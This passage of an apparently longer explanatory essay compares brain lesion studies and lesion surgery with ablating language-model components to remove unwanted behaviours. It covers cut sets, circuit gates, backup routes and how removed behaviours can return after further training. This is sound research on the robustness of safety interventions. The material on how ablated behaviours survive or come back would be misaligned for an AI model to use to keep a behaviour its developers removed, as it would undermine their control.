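If each of two brain areas is damaged in 10% of patients, about 95 of 500 patients will have the deficit when the function needs both areas, but only about five will when either is enough. Lesion mapping therefore has low power to detect deficits that arise only from a combination of injuries, as Moore and colleagues warn. Random ablation of a model has the same weakness, because ablating a random tenth of the components will include both members of any given pair only about 1% of the time. But a researcher who suspects a particular pair can ablate both, which a neurologist can't do.

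Some functions have a necessary brain area, though others may not. De Wit and Matheson, who are critical of brain mapping in general, accept that damage to early visual areas causes predictable gaps in the visual field. Even where no single area is necessary, a set of areas can be. If either area 1 or area 2 can support a function, at least one of them must work.

### How degenerate is a function?

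Price and Friston proposed measuring the "minimum number of areas that must be removed before a function is lost" (quoted in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*). A function with a single indispensable area scores 1, and lifting a cup scores 2 because a person can do it with either hand.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, offer a different measure, based on a theory of the brain as a system that infers the causes of what it observes. Let s stand for a possible cause, such as "the right hand lifted the cup". P(s) is how probable the system takes that cause to be before observing anything, and Q(s) is how probable it takes it to be afterwards. Summing over all possible causes:

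degeneracy = −Σ Q(s) ln Q(s)

redundancy = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s)/P(s)]

Degeneracy is the entropy of the final beliefs, or how uncertain the system remains about which cause was at work. Redundancy is how far the system had to move from its initial beliefs, which counts as a penalty in the theory. Redundancy equals −Σ Q(s) ln P(s) minus degeneracy.

Suppose the system's observations show that someone has lifted a cup but not which hand they used, and the system assigns each hand a probability of one half both before and after observing this. Degeneracy is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and redundancy is zero. If the observations also show that the person used the right hand, degeneracy falls to zero and redundancy rises to 0.69. If the system had assigned the right hand a probability of 90% from the start, redundancy would be only about 0.11.

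These quantities differ from redundancy and degeneracy as most biologists use the words. Entropy does not depend on whether the possible causes resemble each other, so two identical engines can score as high as sails and oars. Entropy can also be low when a good backup exists. If someone lifts cups with the right hand 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06, even though the left hand could take over. Price and Friston's count is still 2. Their count is the better guide to whether a removal will last, because it measures what the system could do after losing its usual route.

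Sajid and colleagues also damaged a simulated system that heard a word and had to repeat it. It got about 70% of the words right after damage to either of two sets of connections, but about 26% after damage to both, little better than guessing among the four words used. The two sets were not alternative ways of doing the same task, so this is better evidence that injuries can combine to do disproportionate harm than that one set was backing up the other.

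The 2021 simulation included a usual system and a less practised alternative. Completely disconnecting the usual system led the model to use the alternative, while partly damaging both did much more lasting harm. With both impaired, the model had difficulty selecting between them. This suggests that weakening every route may remove a behaviour more effectively than destroying one.

### Routes and cut sets

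Price and Friston's proposed measure is the size of the smallest cut set, where a cut set is a set of parts whose joint removal stops every route to a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has two routes, one that needs parts 1 and 2 and another that needs parts 3 and 4. Removing any single part leaves one route intact, so the behaviour survives. Removing parts 1 and 2 together also fails, because they belong to the same route. The smallest cut sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, each with one part from each route.

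If both routes also needed a fifth part, that part would be a cut set by itself. Such a bottleneck is the best case for the removal argument, because removing one part closes every existing route. But a part used by several routes to one behaviour may well be used by other behaviours too.

Many behaviours depend on the combined contribution of several components rather than on routes that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose four attention heads add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit of an unwanted word, and the model produces the word whenever the total is at least 5. The intact total is 8, so the model still produces the word after losing up to 3, which means that removing any single head is not enough. Removing the largest head and any other, or both heads that add 2, stops the word.

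A cut set for one prompt may not be a cut set for another. Suppose a second prompt leads another component to add 1 to the same logit. The heads can then lose 4 without the word disappearing, so removing the two heads that add 2 each is no longer enough. A developer who removed those two heads would see the word disappear on the first prompt but return on the second.

Single ablations are more informative when the heads' contributions add together, provided that the researcher measures the logit and doesn't just check whether the word appears. The researcher can then add up how much removing each head lowers the logit to find which sets of heads must be removed to stop the word from appearing. This works only if the remaining heads keep contributing the same amount. Backup heads break that assumption because they contribute much more once the usual heads are gone.

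When separate routes can each produce the behaviour on their own, ablating any single component has no effect, so single ablations don't show which combination to try. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 481 million sets of five. A determined researcher could test every set of three in a model this small, but the 11,611 connections that Li, Davies and Nadeau counted in the same model form about 67 million pairs and 261 billion sets of three. Each set also needs testing on many prompts.

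### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of logic to the connections inside a transformer. It describes a component that receives signals from several earlier components as a gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions. The table shows what happens to a receiver with two inputs.

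| Gate | One input ablated | Both inputs ablated | Both ablated, then one restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Stops | Stops | Stays off |
| OR | Little or no change | Stops | Works again |
| ADDER | Weakens | Loses both contributions | Partly recovers |

Most methods for finding a circuit, the part of a model that performs a given task, ablate connections and keep those whose removal changes the output. At an OR gate, where either input is enough to produce the output, ablating just one changes nothing. Some methods test connections in order and leave each one ablated if removing it seems harmless. These find only one input to the gate, because ablating the first makes the second essential, and which one they find depends on the order. Methods that estimate every connection's effect from gradients, without ablating anything, find neither input.

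Chen and colleagues therefore add the reverse procedure, denoising. They run the model on an altered text that calls for a different answer, then restore signals from the original text to see which ones bring back the original answer. Restoring either input to an OR gate restores its output, so denoising finds both inputs. It misses AND gates because restoring one input does nothing while the other is still missing.

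They tested this on GPT-2 small with the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson used. They classified connections as OR if denoising found them and ablation did not. Removing one of these connections had little effect on the output, but the classification nearly guarantees that result, so it is weak confirmation. Two other findings are more informative. The OR gates almost always received their inputs from heads that earlier researchers had identified as doing the same job, so they look more like redundancy than degeneracy, at least on this task. The AND gates tended to combine heads with different jobs.

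Chen and colleagues also removed whole circuits from the model, which is close to what a developer would do to get rid of a behaviour. They compared circuits found by ablation alone with circuits of the same size found by combining ablation and denoising. Across three language tasks, removing the circuits found by the combined method hurt the model's performance more. The difference was largest for the gradient-based method, which misses OR gates entirely when it uses ablation alone. So the connections that ablation alone missed were supporting the task, even though removing any one of them seemed harmless.

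The smallest set of connections that can perform a task differs from the smallest set whose removal stops it. Performing the task requires every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while stopping it requires removing every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Both sets include all the ADDER inputs. A researcher looking for the most compact explanation of a behaviour will therefore tend to leave out connections that a developer needs to remove.

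Chen and colleagues note that testing combinations of connections would find complete OR gates, but that it makes the search an NP problem. They presumably mean NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee an answer without the work growing explosively as the model gets larger. This applies to finding the smallest cut set, while finding a cut set of any size can be much easier. In the example with routes {1,2} and {3,4}, one can start with all four parts off and switch them on in order, leaving each one on unless the behaviour returns. Parts 1 and 3 stay on, but parts 2 and 4 each bring the behaviour back and are switched off again. The parts left off, {2,4}, form a cut set, found in four tests. The same procedure would take 144 tests for the heads of GPT-2 small.

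The result may be larger than necessary. If part 5 were a bottleneck for both routes and the researcher switched it on first, the search would still end with {2,4}, even though removing part 5 alone would have been enough. The procedure also assumes that switching a part on never suppresses the behaviour. Sprague's cats, which regained some of their orienting after losing a second part of the brain, show that this assumption can fail. The cut set also covers only the routes that the test prompts use.

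### Null effects and large effects

Premise 3 of the removal argument is that no other part will supply the behaviour, either immediately or after further training. A part may be active even if ablating it has no effect, so the null result is no reason to exclude it from the search for alternatives. In the example with two complete routes, all four parts help produce the behaviour, but ablating any one of them alone has no effect. Similarly, losing the superior colliculus made a difference in the monkeys only when the visual cortex was damaged too.

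A large effect also doesn't show that a part is the only possible source of the behaviour. Suppose the test prompts activate only the route through parts 1 and 2. Ablating part 1 then stops the behaviour, just as it would if every route passed through it. But the route through parts 3 and 4 may respond to other prompts, or may start responding to these ones after fine-tuning. Part 2 is also intact, so further training might have to replace only part 1 to reopen the original route. Removing one part from each route stops the behaviour with the fewest ablations, but it may also leave the fewest parts for further training to replace.

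To tell a bottleneck from one route among several, a researcher has to keep the part ablated and try to get the behaviour back. This means using prompts unlike those in the original test and, if other people will be able to train the model, retraining it. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the part is a bottleneck, but only for the kinds of prompt and training that the researcher tried.

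## How brains compensate for a lesion, from minutes to months

Neuroscientists have long disabled parts of brains and waited to see whether a lost behaviour returns, and it often does. Compensation is any change in the remaining parts that preserves or restores a function after damage. The time it takes is a clue to how it works, since a change that appears within minutes can't depend on weeks of practice. A language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains them, so a model may share some of the brain's fastest forms of compensation but lack the slower ones.

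### The first minutes

To study the first minutes, researchers temporarily disrupt one brain region and measure what happens elsewhere. In people, they often use transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the scalp induces electrical currents in the brain tissue below. Some patterns of pulses suppress activity in that tissue for many minutes.

Hartwigsen, Stockert and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term modulation of the lesioned language network*, applied TMS to 12 people who had mostly recovered their language after a stroke. The strokes had damaged the left side of the brain towards the back but spared the frontal lobe. Forty seconds of stimulation to one left frontal area slowed the patients' judgements of whether a spoken word had two or three syllables, from an average of 1.9 seconds after a sham treatment to 2.4 seconds, but did not increase their errors.

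Brain scans, which began about six minutes after the stimulation, gave some evidence of compensation on the right side. The more a patient slowed down, the more activity rose in the right supramarginal gyrus, the counterpart of a left-side area that the strokes had often damaged. But the average rise across the 12 patients was not statistically significant. Activity also did not rise anywhere when the researchers disrupted a neighbouring frontal area and asked whether each word named something natural or man-made.

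Hartwigsen and colleagues think the right hemisphere was partly compensating for the disruption. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because activity rose most in the patients who slowed down most, and successful compensation should have protected them from slowing. The stimulation might instead have released the right hemisphere from inhibition and made performance worse. Hartwigsen and colleagues reply that such a release should have appeared directly opposite the stimulated area, which it did not. Patients with stronger fibre tracts on the right also slowed down less. Disrupting both areas in the same patient would be a more decisive test. Performance should get worse if the right side is compensating and better if it is interfering, but the test would be risky in people who already have brain damage.

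The dorsal premotor cortex helps to select movements, and its left side normally dominates. When experimenters applied TMS to the left side in healthy people, activity rose on the right even when performance did not suffer. It rose only while people were choosing an action, not while they were carrying it out. Disrupting the right side as well did impair performance, so the extra activity had been supporting the behaviour. The same area seems to matter after a stroke. Johansen-Berg, Rushworth and colleagues applied TMS to the premotor cortex on patients' undamaged side just after a signal to move, which slowed the patients' finger movements by 12% compared with controls.

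It is hard to tell compensation from a side effect of the damage without a second disruption. Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, recorded single neurons in two monkeys while a drug silenced the part of the motor cortex that controls one hand. Within half an hour, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides fired differently during movements of either arm. These changes varied widely from neuron to neuron and did not preserve the behaviour. The monkeys could still pick up some food pellets with the affected hand after half an hour, but none after three hours. Moreau-Debord and colleagues doubt that such early changes actively help movement, though the changes may shape later recovery.

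Compensation can also restore one function without restoring another. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment on mice that had come to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. The hippocampus holds maps of familiar places. The experimenters took the hippocampal cells that had been active in the cocaine-paired place, about 6% of the main cell type in the part of the hippocampus they studied, and made them sensitive to light. When they used light to silence these cells, other cells that had been quiet became active and formed an alternative map of the same place.

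In a neutral enclosure, this switch took place during a 30-second pulse of light. Over six days of repeated pulses, the newly active cells also began to fire more when the light was off, while the original cells fired less. After the same treatment in the cocaine-paired place, the mice lost their preference for it, and another dose of cocaine did not restore the preference. The replacement cells provided a map of the place without its association with the drug. For a developer, this would be the ideal outcome of an ablation, because it removes the unwanted disposition while keeping the useful function. The result depended on choosing cells by their activity in one particular place, and on replacement cells that had no part in the original memory.

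### When silencing does more harm than removal

Rapid eye movements, or saccades, give an early sign that temporary and permanent loss can have different effects. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both help to produce saccades. Each connects directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers a saccade. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews experiments in which monkeys permanently lost one or both structures. Losing either one caused only a passing deficit, but losing both caused a lasting one. This looks like degeneracy, meaning that either structure can produce saccades without the other.

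But when experimenters numbed the colliculus with lidocaine and stimulated the frontal eye field, they could trigger a saccade only about half the time, and the eyes landed less accurately than usual. If each structure could do the job immediately, numbing the colliculus should not have impaired these saccades. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the surviving structure can take over, but only after a delay. The comparison is imperfect because an electrode triggered the saccades here, while the monkeys in the lesion studies made them on their own. Even so, it suggests that a cut set found soon after damage may be too small once the rest of the system has had time to adjust.

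Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a sharper conflict between the effects of temporarily suppressing a brain region and removing it. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that had lost their motor cortex performed this skill normally when tested five to ten days later. Yet a tiny injection of muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, severely disrupted the skill, although it directly affected a much smaller volume of the motor cortex than the lesions had removed. One rat went through both procedures. It performed badly under the drug. Its motor cortex was later removed, and ten days after surgery it performed as well as it had before the procedures.

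In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region also did more harm than destroying it. The region, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which began singing again two days later, much as they had before. Five other birds sang within about 20 minutes of receiving muscimol in Nif, but they produced a formless babble like that of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Practice can't explain why the birds with lesions did better, because they had not sung during those two days. The rats had not practised between surgery and testing either.

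To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with the most complete lesions, HVC's resting activity fell sharply at once, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. An exponential recovery at that rate would restore about 95% of the lost activity in ten hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the songs were back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. Larger lesions to Nif caused larger initial changes in HVC, which supports the idea that the loss of Nif's input caused the changes.

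A simulation suggests how this could work. It treated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, with some extra excitation from Nif. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and receives 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, so the chain breaks and the song stops. If the neuron's threshold falls to 8, the chain works again, although nothing has replaced Nif. Neurons adjust their sensitivity when their activity stays unusually low, a process called homeostatic regulation. The simulation predicted that songs would slow down and break off early, then recover, and the birds' songs did. Otchy and colleagues say that other mechanisms remain possible.

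HVC's loss of activity is an unusually clear example of diaschisis, the temporary disturbance of regions far from a lesion, because the researchers could record both the disturbance and the recovery. Diaschisis can make a lesion seem to have destroyed a function when the region that performs it is intact but temporarily unable to work. It seems to require a substantial loss of input. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that stimulating Nif's fibres in HVC with light for 200 milliseconds did not change the songs of four birds.

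### Was the region doing the work?

Suppose a behaviour stops when a brain region is silenced, then returns while that region is still inactive. Either another region has taken over, or the silenced region never produced the behaviour and its silencing disrupted a region that did. Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs, and permissive if its activity only allows other regions to work. On their account, Nif is permissive for adult song.

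Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, discuss similar conflicts in the sensory cortex of mice and add one of their own. Together with Otchy and colleagues' results, they look like this:

| Task | Region | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed lever presses (rats) | Motor cortex | Severe deficit | Normal when tested after 5–10 days |
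| Song (zebra finches) | Nif | Formless babble | Normal when singing resumed on day 2 |
| Whisker task | Barrel cortex | Deficit | Recovery in about two days, with practice |
| Telling tones apart (mice) | Auditory cortex | No recovery over several hours | Recovery within a few hours |
| Detecting faint patterns (mice) | Primary visual cortex | Severe deficit | Substantial but incomplete recovery over a week |

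Recovery by itself doesn't show that a region was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that other circuits may well be able to take over even from an instructive region. They also suggest one reason why temporary silencing can do more harm than a lesion. Silencing usually leaves some activity behind, which the regions receiving it may treat as a normal signal even though it no longer carries information about the sound. This is close to what Li and Janson call spoofing in models. This leftover activity might help explain why, in the experiment with tones, mice recovered after losing the auditory cortex but not during a similar period of silencing. However, Quintana and colleagues raise the possibility that lesions trigger compensation that silencing does not.

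To separate the two explanations, Quintana and colleagues trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a faint pattern. They first used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting the pattern on those trials. They then silenced the region throughout each session for six days, and performance recovered. Finally, they went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned in the same session that the schedule changed. If the region had been merely permissive, and another region had adjusted to working without it, silencing it should no longer have impaired detection.

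If another region had adjusted and then lost the adjustment because the visual cortex worked normally between sessions, the mice should also have started each day of continuous silencing badly, but they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally guides the behaviour, and that the mice learned to use another source of visual information but ignored it whenever the visual cortex was available most of the time. The light reduced firing in the visual cortex by only about 76% in test recordings, so the mice might have learned to use the remaining activity. That can't be the whole explanation, because mice also recovered much of their ability after the researchers removed their visual cortex.

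Under both explanations, the first lesion is not enough to remove a behaviour, but the second target differs. If another region has replaced the lost one, the replacement must be removed too, whereas if the lost region was permissive, the better target is the region it supported. Destroying Nif interrupts a zebra finch's song for a day or two, while adult birds that lose HVC on both sides produce only babble. An experimenter who saw only the effect of muscimol could easily have chosen Nif as the target.

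### Weeks and months

Slower recovery does not always depend on practice either. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, researchers gave zebra finches a gene for a toxin that blocks the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs degraded within days and recovered over several weeks. The recovery did not need lMAN, a region usually considered critical for learning and changing songs. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes birds that recovered without singing while awake. The researchers suspect that the birds' brains replayed the song during sleep and that this replay rewired them, but they had not yet recorded it.

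Which part of the brain takes over may depend on how much tissue is lost. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of experiments on primates. In the first, the physiologist Charles Sherrington and colleagues removed the whole arm area of the motor cortex, and the animals recovered most skilled acts, such as peeling a banana. Removing the neighbouring cortex, or the matching area on the other side, caused no new impairment, so neither seemed responsible for the recovery. Later experimenters removed smaller patches from the motor cortex of monkeys, which recovered their ability to open puzzle boxes. In these monkeys, stimulating the surrounding cortex moved the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back. A small lesion may leave nearby tissue of the same kind that can take over, which a larger lesion would destroy.

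An animal may also recover its success at a task by doing it differently. Lopes and colleagues describe monkeys that had lost the corticospinal tract, the direct connection from the cortex to the spinal cord. They could no longer pinch small pieces of food between two fingers, so they scooped them up with a coarser grip. Similarly, Slonina and colleagues point out that an animal trained to tell rising from falling tones may simply listen to the first or last pitch if the two kinds of tone cover different enough ranges. Losing the auditory cortex then impairs performance much less than when both cover the same range. In both cases, researchers who score only success would count the new strategy as a full recovery.

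A skill that seems fully recovered may be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Lopes and colleagues had rats without a motor cortex run an obstacle course. By many measures, these rats did as well as intact ones on repeated trials, but they coped worse when obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. This limits what we can conclude from the finding that rats can press a lever normally without a motor cortex, because nothing unexpected happened in the lever task. Like the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong, this result is a reason to doubt premise 4 when the tests are narrow.

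People whose motor cortex is badly damaged by a stroke usually regain some movement, especially with training, but often have permanent weakness or paralysis. One likely reason is that in humans and some other primates, the corticospinal tract connects directly to the neurons that drive the muscles, whereas in rats and cats it mostly ends on other cells. Other routes from the brain to the spinal cord survive the damage in people, but they can't fully replace the direct one, particularly for fine control of the fingers. Compensation is therefore limited by what the remaining routes can do, even with practice.

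### Three processes, and their counterparts in a model

Slonina and colleagues list several processes that can contribute to recovery, from healing after surgery to relearning the task. Three are useful to distinguish when comparing brains with language models: use of a route that was already available, a change in the balance of existing activity, and new learning. These can occur together. For example, the mice with a silenced visual cortex probably had another source of visual information from the start, but needed experience before they used it.

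An existing route can compensate as soon as the usual one fails, as the right premotor cortex seems to do after TMS to the left premotor cortex. This requires no change to the connections, so it can also happen in a model with frozen weights. The total effect of an ablation already includes this compensation on the tested prompts.

Balance can change quickly or slowly, but only the fast change has a close counterpart in a frozen model. In the mouse hippocampus, silencing one set of cells allowed others to become active within seconds, and Sprague's cats regained some of their ability to orient when a second lesion removed an inhibitory influence. Similarly, ablating a model component that opposes another can immediately increase the other's effect. In the slow change, neurons adjust their sensitivity over hours or days. This can't happen in a frozen model because its fixed weights determine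 how strongly each neuron responds to a given input. If ablating a component disturbs a later layer, running the model repeatedly won't reduce the disturbance.

New learning requires changes to connections, so a model normally needs further training to learn something new. The main exception is that a model with fixed weights can adapt to the text in its context. A user can supply examples of the missing behaviour, or the model can write out a failed attempt and then try another method. Either could restore the behaviour for the length of a conversation.

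Ablating a component in a frozen model is therefore more like silencing Nif with muscimol than like destroying it and waiting two days. If the component was permissive, the behaviour may stay away until someone trains the model, which is longer than it would in a bird. But the components that produce the behaviour are still there, and training might only need to readjust their sensitivity. The finches recovered their songs without practising them, so a model might also recover a behaviour during training that contains no examples of it.

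The analogy with brains does not guarantee that unrelated training will revive an ablated behaviour. Under homeostatic regulation, a neuron whose activity has fallen becomes more sensitive regardless of what the activity was for, whereas training changes a weight only if the change is expected to improve the model's score on the training examples. Unrelated training would be most likely to revive the behaviour if the new task also depends on the layers that the ablation disturbed, since repairing them for that task could also restore the behaviour.

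## Brain surgery that removes an unwanted symptom

Surgeons sometimes destroy brain tissue to stop a symptom such as seizures or tremor. This is the closest human counterpart to ablating part of a model to remove a behaviour. The surgeon wants the symptom to stay away for years and the patient to keep every other ability. Compensation by the remaining tissue helps a stroke patient, but it can be a problem here if it brings the symptom back.

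*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) describes how this kind of surgery rose, declined and returned. From the 1920s to the 1940s, surgeons made lesions to treat epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and psychiatric disorders. Many of these operations did little good or had unacceptable side effects. Better drugs later replaced much of this surgery, as did deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode sends electrical pulses to the same targets. Doctors can adjust the stimulation or switch it off, but they can't undo a lesion. Interest in lesions has revived partly because surgeons can now make small ones with focused ultrasound, without opening the skull.

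Both the results and what surgeons know before they operate vary with the condition. In some kinds of epilepsy, they can find where the seizures start. In tremor, they know a structure that the abnormal signal seems to pass through. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, they have a theory about the circuit and the results of earlier operations.

### Epilepsy: removing the source

People with temporal-lobe epilepsy often have seizures in which they stare blankly and lose awareness. In *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Surgery for Temporal-Lobe Epilepsy*, Wiebe, Blume and colleagues (2001) assigned 40 patients to surgery and 40 to another year of drug treatment. After a year, 58% of the surgery group had been free of seizures that impaired awareness, compared with 8% of the drug group. The surgery group included four patients who never had the operation, so the 58% may understate what surgery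 achieves. But patients kept taking their drugs after surgery, and only 38% of the surgery group were free of all seizures, including the brief warning sensations called auras.

Wiebe and colleagues had good evidence of where each patient's seizures started. They recorded seizures with electrodes on the head and, in six patients, with electrodes inside the skull. They checked the recordings against brain scans and psychological tests, and turned down two patients because the results disagreed. The trial also excluded anyone whose scans showed equally severe damage in both temporal lobes.

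Even so, the surgeons removed a lot of tissue: up to 6.5 cm of the temporal lobe, the amygdala, and usually about 4 cm of the hippocampus. Two patients lost enough verbal memory to interfere with their jobs, and 22 lost part of their visual field, though without symptoms. Removing more tissue can make up for not knowing exactly where in the lobe the seizures start, but it puts other functions at risk.

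*Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* (Englot, 2026) describes two later randomized trials with similar results. One studied patients whose epilepsy had only recently stopped responding to drugs. In the second year, 11 of the 15 assigned to surgery were free of seizures, compared with none of the 23 who had only drugs. In the other trial, 77% of children were free of seizures a year after surgery, compared with 7% of those on drugs alone.

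Patients who are free of seizures one year after surgery often relapse later. *Structural Brain Network Abnormalities and the Probability of Seizure Recurrence After Epilepsy* followed 51 patients after temporal-lobe surgery, and 42 of them had no seizures other than auras at the end of the first year. The last column of this table is an estimate from the study's yearly counts. It assumes that patients who dropped out of the study relapsed at the same rate as those who stayed.

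| Years since surgery | Patients followed who had not relapsed before | New relapses | Estimated share of the 42 still seizure-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42 | 3 | 93% |
| 3 | 34 | 5 | 79% |
| 4 | 24 | 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 61% |

The numbers are small, but relapses showed no sign of having stopped by the fifth year. The decline was slower in a larger series of 502 patients (Alsemari, Al-Otaibi and colleagues, 2014, *Epilepsy Surgery Series*). The share of temporal-lobe surgery patients with good outcomes, which could include a few days with seizures each year, fell from 79.6% at one year to 67% at five. Englot cites a study in which about half of adults were free of disabling seizures ten years after surgery. A trial that stops at one year will therefore miss many of the eventual failures.

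These figures don't show whether the seizures came back from tissue the surgeon left behind or from somewhere else. Englot reports that when a patient has a distinct lesion, removing all of it makes lasting success more likely, which suggests that leftover tissue causes at least some of the recurrences. *The Concept of Drug-Resistant Epileptogenic Zone* gives seizure-freedom rates of 55–70% after temporal-lobe surgery and 30–50% after surgery elsewhere in the brain. One plausible reason for the difference is that the source is harder to find and remove completely outside the temporal lobe.

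### Tremor: cutting a pathway

Essential tremor makes the hands shake during movement or when a person holds up their arms. Surgeons usually treat it by destroying part of the ventral intermediate nucleus, a region of the thalamus that relays signals from the cerebellum to the motor cortex. They can do this without knowing where the tremor starts, as long as the signals causing it have to pass through the nucleus to reach the muscles. Surgeons discovered the treatment partly by luck, when a patient's tremor improved after an operation accidentally damaged the thalamus.

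With focused ultrasound, surgeons can first heat the target just enough to disable it briefly. If the tremor stops and no side effects appear, they make a permanent lesion. Ablating a model component at run time before deleting its weights is a similar test. Both tests show only the immediate effect.

The benefit of these lesions seems to last. *The emerging role of high-intensity focused ultrasound (HIFU) as a symptomatic treatment* reports a study by Cosgrove and colleagues in which tremor in the treated hand, measured while patients held a posture, had improved by 73% at both one year and five years. If another pathway had gradually taken over, the improvement should have shrunk. But only 40 patients remained in the study at five years, and those whose tremor had returned may have been more likely to leave. Many patients were also lost to follow-up in *Unilateral magnetic resonance-guided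 focused ultrasound for medication-refractory essential tremor*, which has five-year results for 26 of the 61 patients treated.

Tremor sometimes comes back. *Magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound unilateral thalamotomy for medically refractory essential tremor* reviewed 49 consecutive patients, three of whom reported a recurrence within three years. Surgeons treated two of them again, with satisfactory results. If they aimed at the same nucleus, as seems likely, the tremor had probably returned along the original pathway because the first lesion was too small, since a second lesion there would have done little good if the tremor had returned along a different pathway. The longest follow-up, *Eight‐year outcome of MRI focused ultrasound thalamotomy in essential tremor patients*, by Schlesinger, Sinai and colleagues, reports on only six patients at eight years, when their median tremor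 on the treated side was half its original level.

An average improvement of 73% still leaves about a quarter of the tremor. The lesion also has side effects. According to Joutsa and colleagues, about a third of patients had abnormal sensations such as tingling after ultrasound treatment, and about a third became unsteady. After a year, 9% still had these sensations and 14% were still unsteady.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder: a less certain target

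People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions. Nobody has found a single place in the brain where these symptoms start. One operation, capsulotomy, cuts fibres running from the frontal cortex to deeper structures involved in emotion. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* traces it to the surgeon Jean Talairach, who introduced it in 1949. Another operation, cingulotomy, destroys part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

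Researchers usually count patients as responders if their scores on a standard symptom scale fall by roughly a third, so a responder may still be quite ill. *Radiofrequency Lesioning for Movement and Psychiatric Disorders* cites a meta-analysis in which 49% of capsulotomy patients responded and 20% went into remission. *Gamma knife capsulotomy for intractable OCD* reports that 7 of 12 patients responded to capsulotomy with focused radiation in a trial that used sham surgery as a control.

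The reported success rate of cingulotomy depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders* gives 60–70% on subjective ratings but only 30–45% on validated scales. A developer who scores an ablation loosely could likewise overestimate how well it worked.

Early capsulotomies often did serious harm. *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes 25 patients followed for an average of about 11 years. Almost half responded, but half suffered from apathy and had trouble with planning and self-control. Surgeons later placed smaller lesions lower in the same bundle of fibres. In that group, 56% responded and only one of 55 became apathetic. The two groups had different operations at different times, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that relieving OCD did not require cutting most of the fibres whose loss caused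 apathy.

Surgeons found the better location largely by comparing the results of different lesions. *Gamma knife capsulotomy for intractable OCD* compared lesions using brain scans and found that patients improved most when the lesion included the middle third of the bundle, measured from top to bottom. This statistical association is useful for choosing a target, but it doesn't explain why cutting those fibres helps.

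*Radiofrequency Lesioning for Movement and Psychiatric Disorders* reports that patients took an average of six months to improve after surgeons destroyed the fibres with heat, and that some also needed intensive drug and behavioural treatment. Heat destroys tissue immediately, so if the symptoms had depended directly on signals in those fibres, they should have faded much sooner. The lesion may instead make it easier for the rest of the brain to change.

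The success rates for the three conditions aren't directly comparable, because the epilepsy trials count patients without seizures, the tremor studies average the reduction in tremor, and the OCD studies count partial responders. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a single source or bottleneck is easier to remove than a symptom with several routes, which the surgeon must cut in more places. The weaker results in OCD could also mean that surgeons have not yet found the right target. *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders* notes that cingulotomy works better with larger or repeated lesions, but we would expect that under either explanation.

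### Looking for a circuit behind scattered lesions

Lesions in quite different places sometimes relieve the same symptom, perhaps because they all interrupt a single circuit. If so, a surgeon might be able to find the circuit's bottleneck. Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, is an attempt to find it.

In this method, researchers first mark each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain. They then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest to calculate how closely activity at the lesion's location rises and falls with activity in the rest of the brain. Finally, they combine the results for all the patients and look for regions whose activity correlates with activity at most of the lesion locations.

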